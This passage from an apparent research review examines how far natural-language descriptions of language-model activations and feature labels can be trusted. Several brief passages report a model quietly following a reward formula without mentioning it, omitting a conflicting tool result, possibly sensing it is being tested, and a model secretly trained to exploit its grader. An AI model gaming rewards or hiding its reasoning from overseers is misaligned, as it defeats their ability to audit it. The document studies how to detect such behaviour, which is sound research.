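Here $\alpha$ sets the strength. When it was high enough, Opus stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The method worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd.

Putting the word "mouse" into a description might make the model more likely to write "mouse", whatever the state had been doing. Another experiment avoids this problem. Opus had to give an odd number, but a formula in its instructions rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalized. Adding the resulting direction at a single token made odd answers much more common, and a random direction had less effect. But the set-up was fragile, and the original behaviour didn't reproduce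 through Anthropic's public interface.

These results are evidence against a private code, at least for the edited words, because English edits had the effects an English reader would predict. They also show that the states influenced the output. Šekrst and Geld accept this but doubt that the second experiment reveals a "belief" about rewards. The added direction may act like an instruction stating that even numbers are penalized, and a representation of the task or a mere disposition to write even numbers might respond in the same way. Šekrst and Geld still recommend the procedure as a routine check. If editing a claim doesn't change the reconstruction, researchers should treat the claim as unverified. If it does, they can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether it behaves as the claim predicts.

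### Agreement with other methods

In several case studies, other evidence supported the NLA's descriptions. When a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each SAE feature contributes to an output, also showed features for "ends with 91" firing on the original problem. In another case, Opus answered an English prompt in Russian, and the descriptions repeatedly mentioned Russian. The researchers followed this lead and found faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts but not the responses.

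Case studies like these show that an NLA can suggest a correct hypothesis, but Karvonen and colleagues found that a model given only a description of the strange behaviour often can too. Šekrst and Geld add that independent evidence is hardest to get where people most want to use NLAs, such as for detecting hidden goals. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to detect whether Opus suspected that it was being tested. The measure changed as expected when they made prompts more realistic or steered the model towards or away from suspicion. But a state that represented only how artificial a prompt looked might have changed the same way.

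The researchers also tested a case with a known answer, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 secretly trained to exploit flaws in the system that graded it. The model had learned about these flaws from documents describing an invented Oxford study. AI agents that investigated it with an NLA could find the root cause of its behavior without access to its training data. The descriptions sometimes named the Oxford study even when the prompt was unrelated, which an observer with only the prompt would never guess. However, the verbalizer was a copy of the altered model and had been trained on the same documents. Some of what it wrote may have come from its own training rather than the activation, as in the tests where describing models reported facts that only they had learned.

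Bazzani and Mossing compared NLA descriptions with a suitable baseline, the text itself. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. The NLA had brought out information that Qwen could not report from the text. That information was still available in the text, since the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone.

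### Training that reduces false claims

If the reward causes the false claims, changing it should reduce them. Bazzani and Mossing added a judge that rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. When they used it throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For a text about a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the standard NLA invented a UC Berkeley student organization and a Korean club at Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the judge described an academic event involving Korean language or culture, probably at a university.

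Bazzani and Mossing treat this vagueness as a fault, so they used the judge only for the last 50 rounds of training. That made claims about the text considerably more accurate, with little loss on most other tests and only slightly vaguer writing. But if the activation doesn't contain the university's name, a lossy but faithful description should look much like the vague one. An auditor may prefer more detail, but only if it is true.

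The forum post reports an experiment that rewarded the verbalizer for names and numbers that appear in the source text. The share of its names and numbers that appear there rose from 12% to 42%, while FVE barely moved, from 0.413 to 0.419. Many of the false names were therefore unnecessary for that level of reconstruction. The evidence comes from one model, and the reward and the test used the same check, an exact word match.

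Checking claims against the text has a drawback, because it may teach the verbalizer to report the text instead of the model's state. Lek and colleagues therefore changed the reconstruction task and left the text out of it. Their starting point is that a single best guess can make a useful description look worthless. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and the description states correctly that it is horizontal. Left and right average to zero, so no single guess improves on having no description. For activations of length 1, the lowest achievable error given a description $z$ is

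$$2 - 2\,\lVert \mathbb{E}[h \mid z] \rVert$$

This equals 2 both with and without the word "horizontal". Their version, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to denoise. If the noisy copy points somewhere between up and right, "horizontal" indicates that the original pointed right, so the word earns a reward.

| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard NLA | Unsupported or contradicted claims, Flow-NLA |
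|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

The descriptions remained about as useful for classifying texts, but slightly less useful for predicting the behaviour of two of the three models. Most claims were still unsupported or false. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward can also favour false wording.

Dingeto instead changed the model under study, training it to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. In the artificial stories, descriptions from new NLAs then gave those facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On Pythia-160M, a small real model, the descriptions gave 44% to 46% of the facts correctly, compared with almost none without the change. The method doesn't help with a model that has already been trained, but the results suggest that verbalizers produce some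 made-up details because the real ones are missing from the activation or hard to read there.

### A mixture of loss and expectation

Neither loss nor expectation alone explains these results. The verbalizer kept finding the right theme, and its descriptions came to distinguish between nearly identical texts during training, which would not have happened if it were only guessing what an observer would expect. But better reconstruction came with more false claims in all three models that Lek and colleagues trained, whereas descriptions that only left things out would be incomplete but true.

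The evidence better fits the mixed case, in which the verbalizer reads a theme from the activation and adds details that usually go with it. Reconstruction training encourages this because a typical detail often brings the rebuilt activation closer to the original, and the training doesn't reward the verbalizer for leaving out details it can't read. False details can still carry some information, as the partly correct surname and "Bing Maps" suggest, but a reader can't tell which part of a false name to trust.

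For the same reason, a high FVE is evidence that a description depends on the activation, but not that it adds anything to what the text would reveal or that its individual claims are true. A stronger test would be to change either what the activation contains or what the verbalizer learned to expect, and check which of the two the description follows.

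## Changing the network or the explainer's training and watching the label

A label's content can come from the feature or from what the explainer has learned to expect. Two matched experiments can separate these sources, one that changes only the network and one that changes only the explainer's training.

| Kind of label | Network changes, explainer stays | Explainer's training changes, network stays |
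|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Label changes | Label stays |
| Expectation-matching | Label stays | Label changes |

The change to the network must not change the clues the explainer sees, such as the feature's top excerpts. Otherwise even an explainer that is guessing will write a new label. A faithful label may also stay the same after small changes if it is short, such as "the word *stop*". The change in training should alter what the explainer expects without making it less competent, since a badly trained explainer writes bad labels for any feature.

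### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

The most drastic way to change a network is to replace its weights with random numbers. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, did this to five models of the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained new SAEs on each of these versions:

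- the ordinary trained model
- the model with every weight replaced by Gaussian noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) left in place
- the model as it was before any training
- a control with trained weights, in which every token received a fresh random vector each time it appeared, so that no word ever looked the same twice

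Llama 3.1 70B wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE and graded them, mainly by fuzzing, which means judging whether a feature fires on the marked tokens. The score is an AUROC, so 0.5 is chance. The trained and random versions of the largest model had overlapping scores, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained one, and the gap narrowed as model size increased.

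The paper plots these results as curves, but it also lists 16 randomly chosen features for each version of the largest model, two from each of eight layers. The table gives their averages. Token entropy measures how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens, and is zero if all the activation falls on one token.

| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Fuzzing score | Token entropy, layers 0–12 | Token entropy, layers 16–28 |
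|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Random, trained embeddings kept | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Random throughout | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Before training | 0.84 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Control | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

With so few features, small differences in score are not meaningful. The difference in entropy at the later layers is much larger, and it matches what Heap and colleagues found in their full samples. Features of the trained model respond to a wider range of tokens in deeper layers, while features of the random models still respond to only one or a few.

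### True labels for random features

These scores might suggest that explainers write whatever sounds likely, regardless of what the network does. But a random network still carries information about its input. Suppose the input $x$ is a mixture of a few active features $z$, combined by a matrix $D$ with some noise $\varepsilon$ added. Multiplying it by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = W(Dz + \varepsilon) = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

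The same few features are active in the result, but along new directions, so an SAE may still be able to find them. Real networks also have non-linear steps, but Heap and colleagues found in toy models that a small random network preserved this sparse structure and may have added to it. They leave open whether preserving or adding sparse structure matters more in language models.

A label for such a feature can be true. One feature of a random network fired on the ampersand, and its label named the ampersand and scored 1.000. Another fired on "vegetables", and its label named that word and scored 0.960. These labels are shallow because the features are shallow. The control supports the same conclusion, since fluent writing was not enough for a high score there. It used the same explainer, scorer and collection of text, but the network no longer received a consistent signal for each word,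 so the labels scored no better than chance.

Other labels combine the right token with a wrong guess about its meaning. A random network's feature for "hand" had the label "References to physical body parts or objects held in the hand". The label scored 0.917, although three of the feature's five printed excerpts contain "on the other hand". A feature for the token "old" had a label about age that scored 0.971, although the feature also fired inside "Bartholdy" and "Euromold". Another label, about polite expressions of gratitude, scored 0.946 but seems unrelated to its excerpts, which contain "couple" and the French "Découvrir". The feature may also fire on thanks in texts that the paper doesn't print.

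The trained model has such labels too. One of its features fired in the surnames Kreep, Kreikas and Kreiger. The explainer labeled it as words starting with "Re" that often indicate repetition or renewal, and the label scored 0.961. The explainer seems to have identified part of the token and then added what "re-" usually means. This is the mixed case again, a correct core with a guessed explanation added.

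Labels for more complex features could be vaguer. At layer 20 of the trained model, a feature fired on the surnames of Lena Dunham, Angelina Jolie and Olivia Colman. Its label described parts of surnames and scored 0.900. The label is true but leaves out that all three people are actors. At layer 28, a feature fired in the company name Procter & Gamble. Its label described fragments of words, often function words, and scored only 0.713. The network could only have learned this feature through training, yet its label was worse than the one for the ampersand feature in a random network.

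Heap and colleagues' experiment isn't a clean version of the first test, because each network had its own SAE, with new features and new excerpts, so no feature had a label from both before and after a change. Similar average scores also don't mean that the labels stayed the same. The experiment shows that a high average score is no evidence that a network has learned anything interesting. Heap and colleagues conclude only this, and don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks.

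### Sparse autoencoders with frozen random parts

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained network and randomized parts of the SAE instead. Most of their tests used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature fires, and its decoder gives each feature a direction used to rebuild the activation. In one baseline, they set the decoder directions at random and froze them. In a softer version, the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. In a third, they froze the encoder's directions and trained only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

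GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 features from each SAE, using up to 15 excerpts per feature. Another copy then used each label to predict whether its feature fired on each of 100 excerpts, half of which activated it. The predictions were right 90% of the time on average for the fully trained SAE and 88% of the time for the soft version (87% in the paper's summary).

That near-tie is less surprising given how much freedom training had. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a learned component of length 0.6, since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, and two random directions in a space with Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Training could also freely change the encoder, which determines when the feature fires, and the labels describe that firing.

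The frozen encoder is therefore the most relevant baseline for labels, and it did much worse. Only about 30% of its features had labels that were right more than 70% of the time. Those labels may have been true, because even a random direction in a trained network's activations can correlate with a topic. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators saw patterns in most of the random directions they examined in BERT.

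Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four types of SAE they tested explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the real features, and the fourth recovered 43%. The SAEs mostly found the common features. This source of error comes before labelling, so an explainer can accurately describe an SAE feature that doesn't correspond to anything the network uses. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves.

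Comparisons with random networks can also take the form of a significance test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title alludes to a brain-imaging study that found apparent activity in a dead salmon, proposes running an interpretability method on $B$ randomized networks as well as the real one. If $k$ of them score at least as high as the real network, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

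With three random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 0.25, and reaching 0.05 takes at least 19. Passing the test would show that the label's score is higher than random networks normally produce, but not that the label is faithful. The label "encouragement to persist" could easily pass if the trained network's feature fired mostly on pep talks for some other reason.

### Changing the activation and keeping the text

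Experiments on whole activations come closer to the first test because they can keep the text the same. In the secret-word experiment by Torrielli and colleagues, for example, the prompts and the NLA's verbalizer stayed fixed, and the descriptions changed with the network's hidden word.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* isolates the change by describing the difference between a fine-tuned network's activation and the original network's. The subtraction should remove much of what both networks take from the text. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the networks tested, and training on such differences improved the results on networks left out of training.

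Bazzani and Mossing computed directions for 58 concepts, added them to Qwen3-8B's activations at layer 12 at various strengths, and checked whether the NLA's description mentioned the added concept. Their standard NLA was trained only on layer 24, but its descriptions mentioned an added concept more reliably when it read layer 12 or 18. It also identified six secret words more reliably from earlier layers. A description may therefore stay the same because the explainer is reading a layer where little of the change is visible, not because it is guessing.

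These results show that descriptions of whole activations can change with the network even when the text stays the same. The tests check only whether a planted word or concept appears in the description, so the rest could still be guesswork.

### The guesses an NLA starts from

NLAs also suit the second experiment, because the verbalizer first learns to imitate Claude's guesses about what a language model is thinking as it reads a text. Claude is prompted to list the four or five features most useful for predicting what comes next, with the last describing the very end of the text.

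Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed this step because an untrained verbalizer has never received such an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. They acknowledge that their prompt deliberately "leads the witness" and must introduce unknown biases, which they didn't study carefully. To limit these biases, they used mostly ordinary text instead of chats, so that Claude would have fewer chances to speculate about an assistant's personality.

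The main training penalizes the verbalizer for drifting from how it wrote after learning from Claude, so Claude's guesses can keep their influence. Does this training replace those guesses with information from the activation, or build on them?

### Starting from Carthage and from false claims

In an experiment that Lek and colleagues cite, Zhang and Turner (2026) changed only Claude's guesses. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code, but used 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. With ordinary guesses, their NLA reached a reconstruction score (FVE) of 0.70, compared with Anthropic's 0.75. Zhang and Turner attribute the difference to the smaller set of documents.

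They first added Cato the Elder's refrain to every guess: "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." They chose it because Qwen almost certainly doesn't hold this view, whereas it might really have, for example, a fondness for seafood. The verbalizer learned to add the sentence reliably, but the sentence disappeared completely within the first 100 of about 780 rounds of reconstruction training.

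Next they had Claude work a love of Carthage into the guesses themselves, for example by comparing the momentum of a list to Carthage's merchant networks. This was harder to remove without losing something useful, yet only 9% of the descriptions mentioned Carthage after 100 rounds, and 0.6% after 200. At the end, 2 of 1,000 descriptions mentioned it, neither with any affection, and one of those was about Carthage College.

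In the third and most informative experiment, Zhang and Turner told Claude to work out what a model might be thinking and then write related statements that were entirely false. For a text about a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. Zhang and Turner then compared an NLA that started from such false statements with the ordinary one, using Claude Opus 4.8 to judge the claims in descriptions of 1,000 new texts.

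| Measure | Ordinary guesses | False guesses |
|---|---|---|
| FVE when the reconstructor reads Claude's guesses, before the main training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE of the finished NLA | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before the main training | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after the main training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation "plausible" if it convinces people, but Zhang and Turner call a claim "plausible" if it is objectively true, such as the claim that a passage about greyhounds is about dogs. They avoid the word "true" because it might suggest that the claim correctly describes the model's computation, and they had no ground truth for checking that. A claim that is implausible in their sense might still describe the activation, though they consider that unlikely.

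The main training almost closed the gap between the two NLAs in reconstruction, but not the gap in how often their claims were true. The ordinary NLA's claims were still about 11 times as likely to be plausible. Both NLAs described the same network, so the difference must come from their training, as expected of expectation-matching descriptions. The ordinary NLA's claims also became less likely to be true as it trained, much as they did for the NLAs of Lek and colleagues.

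The NLA that started from false claims still used the activation. Given a text about exercise that broke off mid-word at "exer", both NLAs wrote about exercise and rehabilitation and quoted "exer", but the one that started from false claims wrongly described the text as about a book. The theme and the last token followed the activation, while the false details were consistent with that NLA's early training.

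The last token may explain much of the high FVE. Claude nearly always quoted the end of the text correctly, even when it was making everything else up, so the "false" guesses were partly true. Zhang and Turner cite earlier work showing that removing the final paragraph of a description, which is about the last token, ruins the reconstruction, while removing the other two paragraphs makes little difference. They also trained an NLA that started from only the final paragraph of Claude's guesses, and it reached an FVE of 0.67 after 540 rounds.

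Their other explanation is that the false claims vary with the text in a way the reconstructor can learn to use. If Claude tends to invent fishing villages for texts about crafts, "fishing villages" becomes a clue to crafts, and reconstruction training may keep it. This would also explain why the Carthage sentence disappeared so quickly. It was the same in every description, so it carried no information about any activation and used up some of the 150-token limit.

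In a quick follow-up run, an NLA first learned to quote the last 64 tokens of the text. Its descriptions looked like loose imitations of the passages, often with the right last word, and its final FVE was 0.67. So three very different kinds of starting text led to almost the same score.

These results come from one fairly small and dated model, with a small set of documents and a single model as judge. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' NLA for Opus 4.6 described texts much more accurately, despite a lower FVE of 0.61. A larger model may depend less on its starting guesses. The false guesses in Zhang and Turner's experiment also contained less usable information than the ordinary ones, as the reconstructor's early score of 0.33 indicates, so the two sets differed in more than the expectations they gave the explainer. A cleaner test would compare two equally good sets of guesses that lead the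 explainer to expect different things.

### Changing the reward or the length of training

Later training also changes an explainer's descriptions. Bazzani and Mossing used a judge late in training to reduce false claims, but it also made the NLA less likely to mention a concept they had added to the activation. One possible reason is that the judge checked claims against text that didn't contain the added concept.

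The length of training also matters. Bazzani and Mossing followed 12 training runs with four kinds of NLA, while the network stayed the same. In the first 100 rounds, scores rose on every test. After that, reconstruction continued to improve, but descriptions of activations from maths problems became less likely to mention a plausible way to solve them, and descriptions of old books became less useful for dating them. The researchers suggest that the verbalizer may have dropped information that contributed little to reconstruction to make room for information that contributed more, such as repeated pieces of the text.

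### Both experiments on a single feature

A clean version of this test for feature labels could use the hypothetical negation and encouragement features, which have the same top excerpts and differ only on weaker ones. Switching between them changes the feature's function but not the most visible clues to it.

If an explainer reads excerpts and activation values, researchers could test it without altering a network. They could keep the text of every excerpt and change the values on the weaker ones, so that the feature appears to activate on either "the bleeding won't stop" or "keep going". To test an explainer that reads a feature's direction, they would need two real features or a fine-tuned network. In both cases, they should also label an unchanged feature several times, because labels vary from one attempt to the next.

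For the second experiment, they would train two copies of the explainer on sets of labels that are equally long and equally accurate. In one set, most features with pep talks among their top excerpts would detect encouragement, and in the other, most would detect negation. Both copies would then label both test features. Let $p_{fe}$ be the share of labels that mention encouragement, where $f$ is 1 for the encouragement feature and 0 for the negation feature, and $e$ is 1 for the copy that learned to expect encouragement and 0 for the other. The effects of the network and of the training are

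$$N = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p_{11} - p_{01}) + (p_{10} - p_{00})\right], \qquad T = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p_{11} - p_{10}) + (p_{01} - p_{00})\right]$$

An explainer that always identifies the feature correctly has $N = 1$ and $T = 0$. One that writes only what it has learned to expect has $N = 0$ and $T = 1$. Most real explainers would probably fall in between, as in this invented example:

| Feature | Explainer that expects encouragement | Explainer that expects negation |
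|---|---|---|
| Encouragement | 95% | 70% |
| Negation | 45% | 10% |

Here $N$ is 0.55 and $T$ is 0.30, so the labels depend on both the feature and the training, but more on the feature.

An explainer that wrote "the word *stop*, among others" every time would score zero on both $N$ and $T$. Its label omits what distinguishes the two features, but it is true of both and doesn't change with the explainer's training. A low $N$ alone therefore doesn't show that the explainer is guessing. If $T$ is also low, the explainer may only be leaving out detail, and allowing a longer label should raise $N$. If $T$ is high, a longer label may just contain more guesses based on the explainer's training.

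## Testing a label on new text and by intervention

Researchers can also keep the network and the explainer fixed and test a label on new text. They write text that fits the label, run it through the network and measure how strongly the feature fires. They repeat this with text that falls just outside the label, where the feature should not fire. No scorer has to guess the activations in this test. In a related test, researchers change the feature's value while the network is generating text and compare the effect with the label.

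### Precision and recall for the "stop" labels

A label's precision is how often the feature fires on texts that fit the label. Its recall is how often the label fits texts on which the feature fires.

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{texts that fit and fire}}{\text{texts that fit}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{texts that fit and fire}}{\text{texts that fire}}$$

Suppose a language model writes 100 texts to fit each label for the hypothetical "stop" feature, and 100 near misses for each. Near misses for "the word *stop*" use other words, as in "don't quit". For "*stop* after *don't*", they put a different word before *stop*, as in "bus stop" or "won't stop". For "encouragement to persist", they use similar wording without urging anybody on, as in "the bleeding won't stop". Recall is measured on 100 excerpts of ordinary text on which the feature fires. As in the earlier example, 60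 contain "don't stop", 40 contain "won't stop", and 70 urge somebody on. All counts are invented.

| Label | Fires on fitting texts | Fires on near misses | Firing excerpts that fit | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the word *stop*" | 30 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| "*stop* after *don't*" | 100 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| "encouragement to persist" | 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

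"The word *stop*" has perfect recall but low precision because it omits a condition, while "*stop* after *don't*" has perfect precision but lower recall because it omits a case. "Encouragement to persist" has the same low precision as the first label, and its recall is also imperfect. A test that used only texts that fit the label would therefore not distinguish the first label from the third. The F1 score, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, barely distinguishes them, at 0.46 and 0.42.

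Errors in both directions don't prove that a label makes a false claim. "A verb after *don't*" would also have low precision and imperfect recall, because it drops a condition and a case, yet "don't" really does help to activate the feature. To tell the two apart, a tester can vary only the property that the label names:

| Kind of text | Contains "don't stop" or "won't stop" | Contains neither |
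|---|---|---|
| Urges somebody on | Fires on 50 of 50 | Fires on 0 of 50 |
| Urges nobody on | Fires on 50 of 50 | Fires on 0 of 50 |

Encouragement makes no difference in either column, so the label's claim is false. It seemed partly right only because encouraging texts often contain the phrase. But changing "don't stop" to "the last stop" stops the feature from firing, so a label that mentions "don't" captures something the feature does depend on. A tester who doesn't know the trigger can rewrite a text on which the feature fires, removing the theme while keeping as many of the words as possible.

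A feature that Paulo and colleagues found in Gemma 2 9B shows why near misses matter. An explainer given only the excerpts that activated the feature most strongly described the concept of a buffer, something that "separates, shields, or protects" one thing from another. Given a random sample of excerpts, it added "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and detection accuracy rose from 0.74 to 0.93. Testing the first label on a sentence about Buffy would have revealed an omission that text about buffer zones could not.

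Many common measures can detect a label that is too broad or one that is too narrow, but not both. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine a neuron that fires on pictures of pets, tested on two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The label "animal" is too broad but gets perfect recall, and "dog" is too narrow but gets perfect precision. The researchers then made correct labels too narrow or too broad and checked whether each of 18 measures lowered the score. Only five did so reliably, including F1 and ordinary correlation. Correlation failed when computed on a mix of top-activating and random excerpts, the version Bills and colleagues used. The usual test with human raters, who see a neuron's strongest inputs and judge whether the label fits them, also failed. That test measures only recall, as *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) also points out.

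### An audit of GPT-4's most confident labels

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) carried out the first rigorous audit of labels written by a language model. They randomly sampled 300 GPT-2 XL neurons from those whose GPT-4 labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. By their count, about 1,700 neurons, or 0.6% of the total, met that standard.

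The precision test used sentences from GPT-3.5, which listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put each one into a sentence. For the recall test, a search of a large body of text found tokens on which the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether they fitted the label. A check by hand found that more than 95% of the resulting sentences were valid.

GPT-4's labels had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. For a typical label, the neuron did not fire on about a third of the text the label covered, and the label missed half of the text on which the neuron fired. The labels did contain information about their neurons, since their F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with random neurons. Among these 300 labels, the simulation score did not predict F1 (the correlation was −0.1).

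Huang and colleagues explain how a label with a high simulation score can be so inaccurate. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and its label is "years 2000 and 2001". The simulation score uses five top-activating excerpts and five random ones. If a share $p$ of all excerpts contain "2001", the chance that at least one random excerpt exposes the mistake is

$$1 - (1-p)^5 \approx 5p$$

If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", the label will almost always get a perfect score. Text written to fit the label would contain "2001" about half the time, which would show that the label's precision is 0.50.

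Much of the missing recall seems to come from labels that omit part of what the neuron responds to. In most of these cases, the neuron also fired on text that was unrelated to the label but shared a coherent concept of its own, as expected of a neuron with several meanings. The researchers also counted any activation above zero as firing, so weak activations that a short label might reasonably ignore lowered recall too.

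Other errors are harder to classify. GPT-4 labelled one neuron "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one adjective, such as "a minor turning point" and "a major turning point", and the neuron fired about as strongly on both. The label is partly true, since the neuron does fire on minor changes, but a reader would wrongly conclude that smallness matters. The researchers inspected 100 labels with recall errors and found that at least six had missed an opposite in this way.

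Another label, "days of the week", left out some words that activated the neuron and included some that didn't. "Google" and "Facebook" also activated it after the word "on", and the days that didn't activate it had no "on" before them. The neuron did activate for "every Wednesday", so a preceding "on" can't be the whole rule. Days of the week often follow "on" in ordinary text, so an explainer looking for a familiar category would easily choose that label.

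The figures also depend on how the tester reads a label. More than 30% of the labels that Bills and colleagues published contain the phrase "related to", which can be read broadly or narrowly. Similarly, "pizza and related food items" could mean all Italian food or just the toppings. A broader reading explains more of the neuron's activations, but it also means the label can be wrong about more texts.

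### Swapping a neuron's value

A neuron can fire on a concept without the network using it to produce its output. To test whether neurons with a given label affect the output, Huang and colleagues ran the model on pairs of prompts. For example, the base prompt $b$ might be "The year after 2023 is" and the source prompt $s$ "The year after 2000 is". They recorded the value $z$ that a neuron $a$ took on the source prompt, then ran the base prompt with that value in place of the neuron's own. If the neuron passes on the year, the model $M$ should now answer 2001:

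$$\tau(M_{a \leftarrow z}(b)) = \tau(M(s))$$

Here $\tau$ is the part of the model's output that matters for the task. The measure is the share of pairs for which the equation holds.

Because a single neuron rarely has much effect, the researchers tested groups of neurons. They merged similar labels into broad concepts, such as numbers, verbs and places, which covered 27% of all the labels. For each concept, they swapped the values of the neurons whose labels scored highest for it. They compared the results with those from swapping randomly chosen neurons, and with those from swapping neurons that fired strongly on tokens for the concept and weakly on others.

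On most tasks, editing neurons chosen by their GPT-4 labels had about as much effect as editing neurons chosen at random. The exception was numbers, where neurons chosen by label had more effect than random ones but much less than those chosen by activation.

Part of the failure comes from using single neurons as the unit of analysis. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as expected, and no label could have changed that. But in the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations best matched a concept accounted for about 80% of the causal effect, and the labels had failed to identify these neurons. Selecting by activation had an advantage, though, because it used tokens from the test itself.

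### How later tests define success

Later researchers mostly moved from neurons to SAE features and automated the writing of test sentences. But *simulation* and EleutherAI's cheaper yes-or-no scoring are still the most widely used methods, according to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026).

Tests on new text use different criteria for success. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) have a language model write five sentences that fit a label and five that don't. The label passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the fitting sentences. *SAGE* (2025), which describes an agent that tests and revises its own labels, uses a stricter criterion. A sentence counts only if it activates the feature to more than half the maximum seen in the ten excerpts that activate the feature most strongly.

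The 86% score that He and colleagues reported for GPT-5's labels on one layer of Gemma 2 9B came from the first kind of test. Only 49% of the sentences written from those labels passed the stricter test of reaching half the maximum. The stricter test isn't always fairer, because a true label that covers a feature's weaker activations will produce sentences that activate it weakly.

The lenient test can pass a false label easily. If "encouragement to persist" has a precision of 0.30 and the unrelated sentences never activate the feature, the label passes whenever at least one of the five fitting sentences does. The chance of that is

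$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$$

The prompt for this test, which He and colleagues also use, specifies negative examples that are "completely unrelated" to the label. Those examples confirm the undisputed point that a feature responds more to pep talks than to tax law.

He and colleagues ran a harder comparison with three people, who each judged 50 features. For each feature, they read a label and chose which of two similar texts activated it. They averaged 31 correct answers with labels from Neuronpedia's default explainer, where guessing would give 25. They averaged 40.7 with Claude Sonnet 4.5's labels and 43.7 with labels from the explainer that He and colleagues had trained. The sample is small, but the results suggest that many default labels identify a feature's general subject and little more.

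### Dart and "Hates"

One of He and colleagues' case studies is a feature in Gemma 2 9B that responds to code in Dart, a programming language from Google. Neuronpedia's label for it was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A sentence written from that label, about putting a button inside an HTML page, produced an activation of zero. The trained explainer's label named Dart, its core library and several of its technical terms. A sentence written from this second label produced an activation of 135.54, above the maximum of 80.59 in Neuronpedia's records.

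He and colleagues call Neuronpedia's label an over-generalization, and the zero is consistent with that. When a label is too broad, most sentences written from it will fail to activate the feature. At a precision of 0.30, a single sentence written for "the word *stop*" would fail 70% of the time. Dart code is still code, so the label mainly omits which language the feature responds to. "Web development" may be a guess, but one sentence isn't enough to tell. The successful sentence also repeated most of the terms in its label, so it doesn't show which of them activated the feature.

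The second feature, which fires on "Hates" in film titles, reached 12.44 on the sentence listing invented titles, more than four times its recorded maximum of 2.97. It scored zero on the sentence based on GPT-5's label, which describes third-person singular verbs. That label probably has high recall and very low precision, like "the word *stop*".

To find out whether GPT-5's label is also false, a tester could compare how the feature responds to a film called *She Hates the Sea* and one called *She Hated the Sea*. If it fires equally on both, the verb's form doesn't matter, and GPT-5 imposed a grammatical category on the feature. If it fires only on the first, the label is true but leaves out almost everything. The rival label's addition about "provocative or humorous themes" also needs testing, because "Hates" and the humour appeared together in the sentence that He and colleagues printed,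 where someone laughs at the absurd titles. A tester could separate them by using a solemn documentary with "Hates" in its title.

### Labels for what a feature does

The tests so far concern what activates a feature. Researchers can also raise a feature's value while the model writes and see what changes. Paulo and colleagues call their version intervention scoring. The model continues a prompt twice, once normally and once with the feature boosted. A scorer then calculates how probable the label $z$ is after reading each continuation:

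$$S = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z \mid \text{boosted text}) - \log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\right]$$

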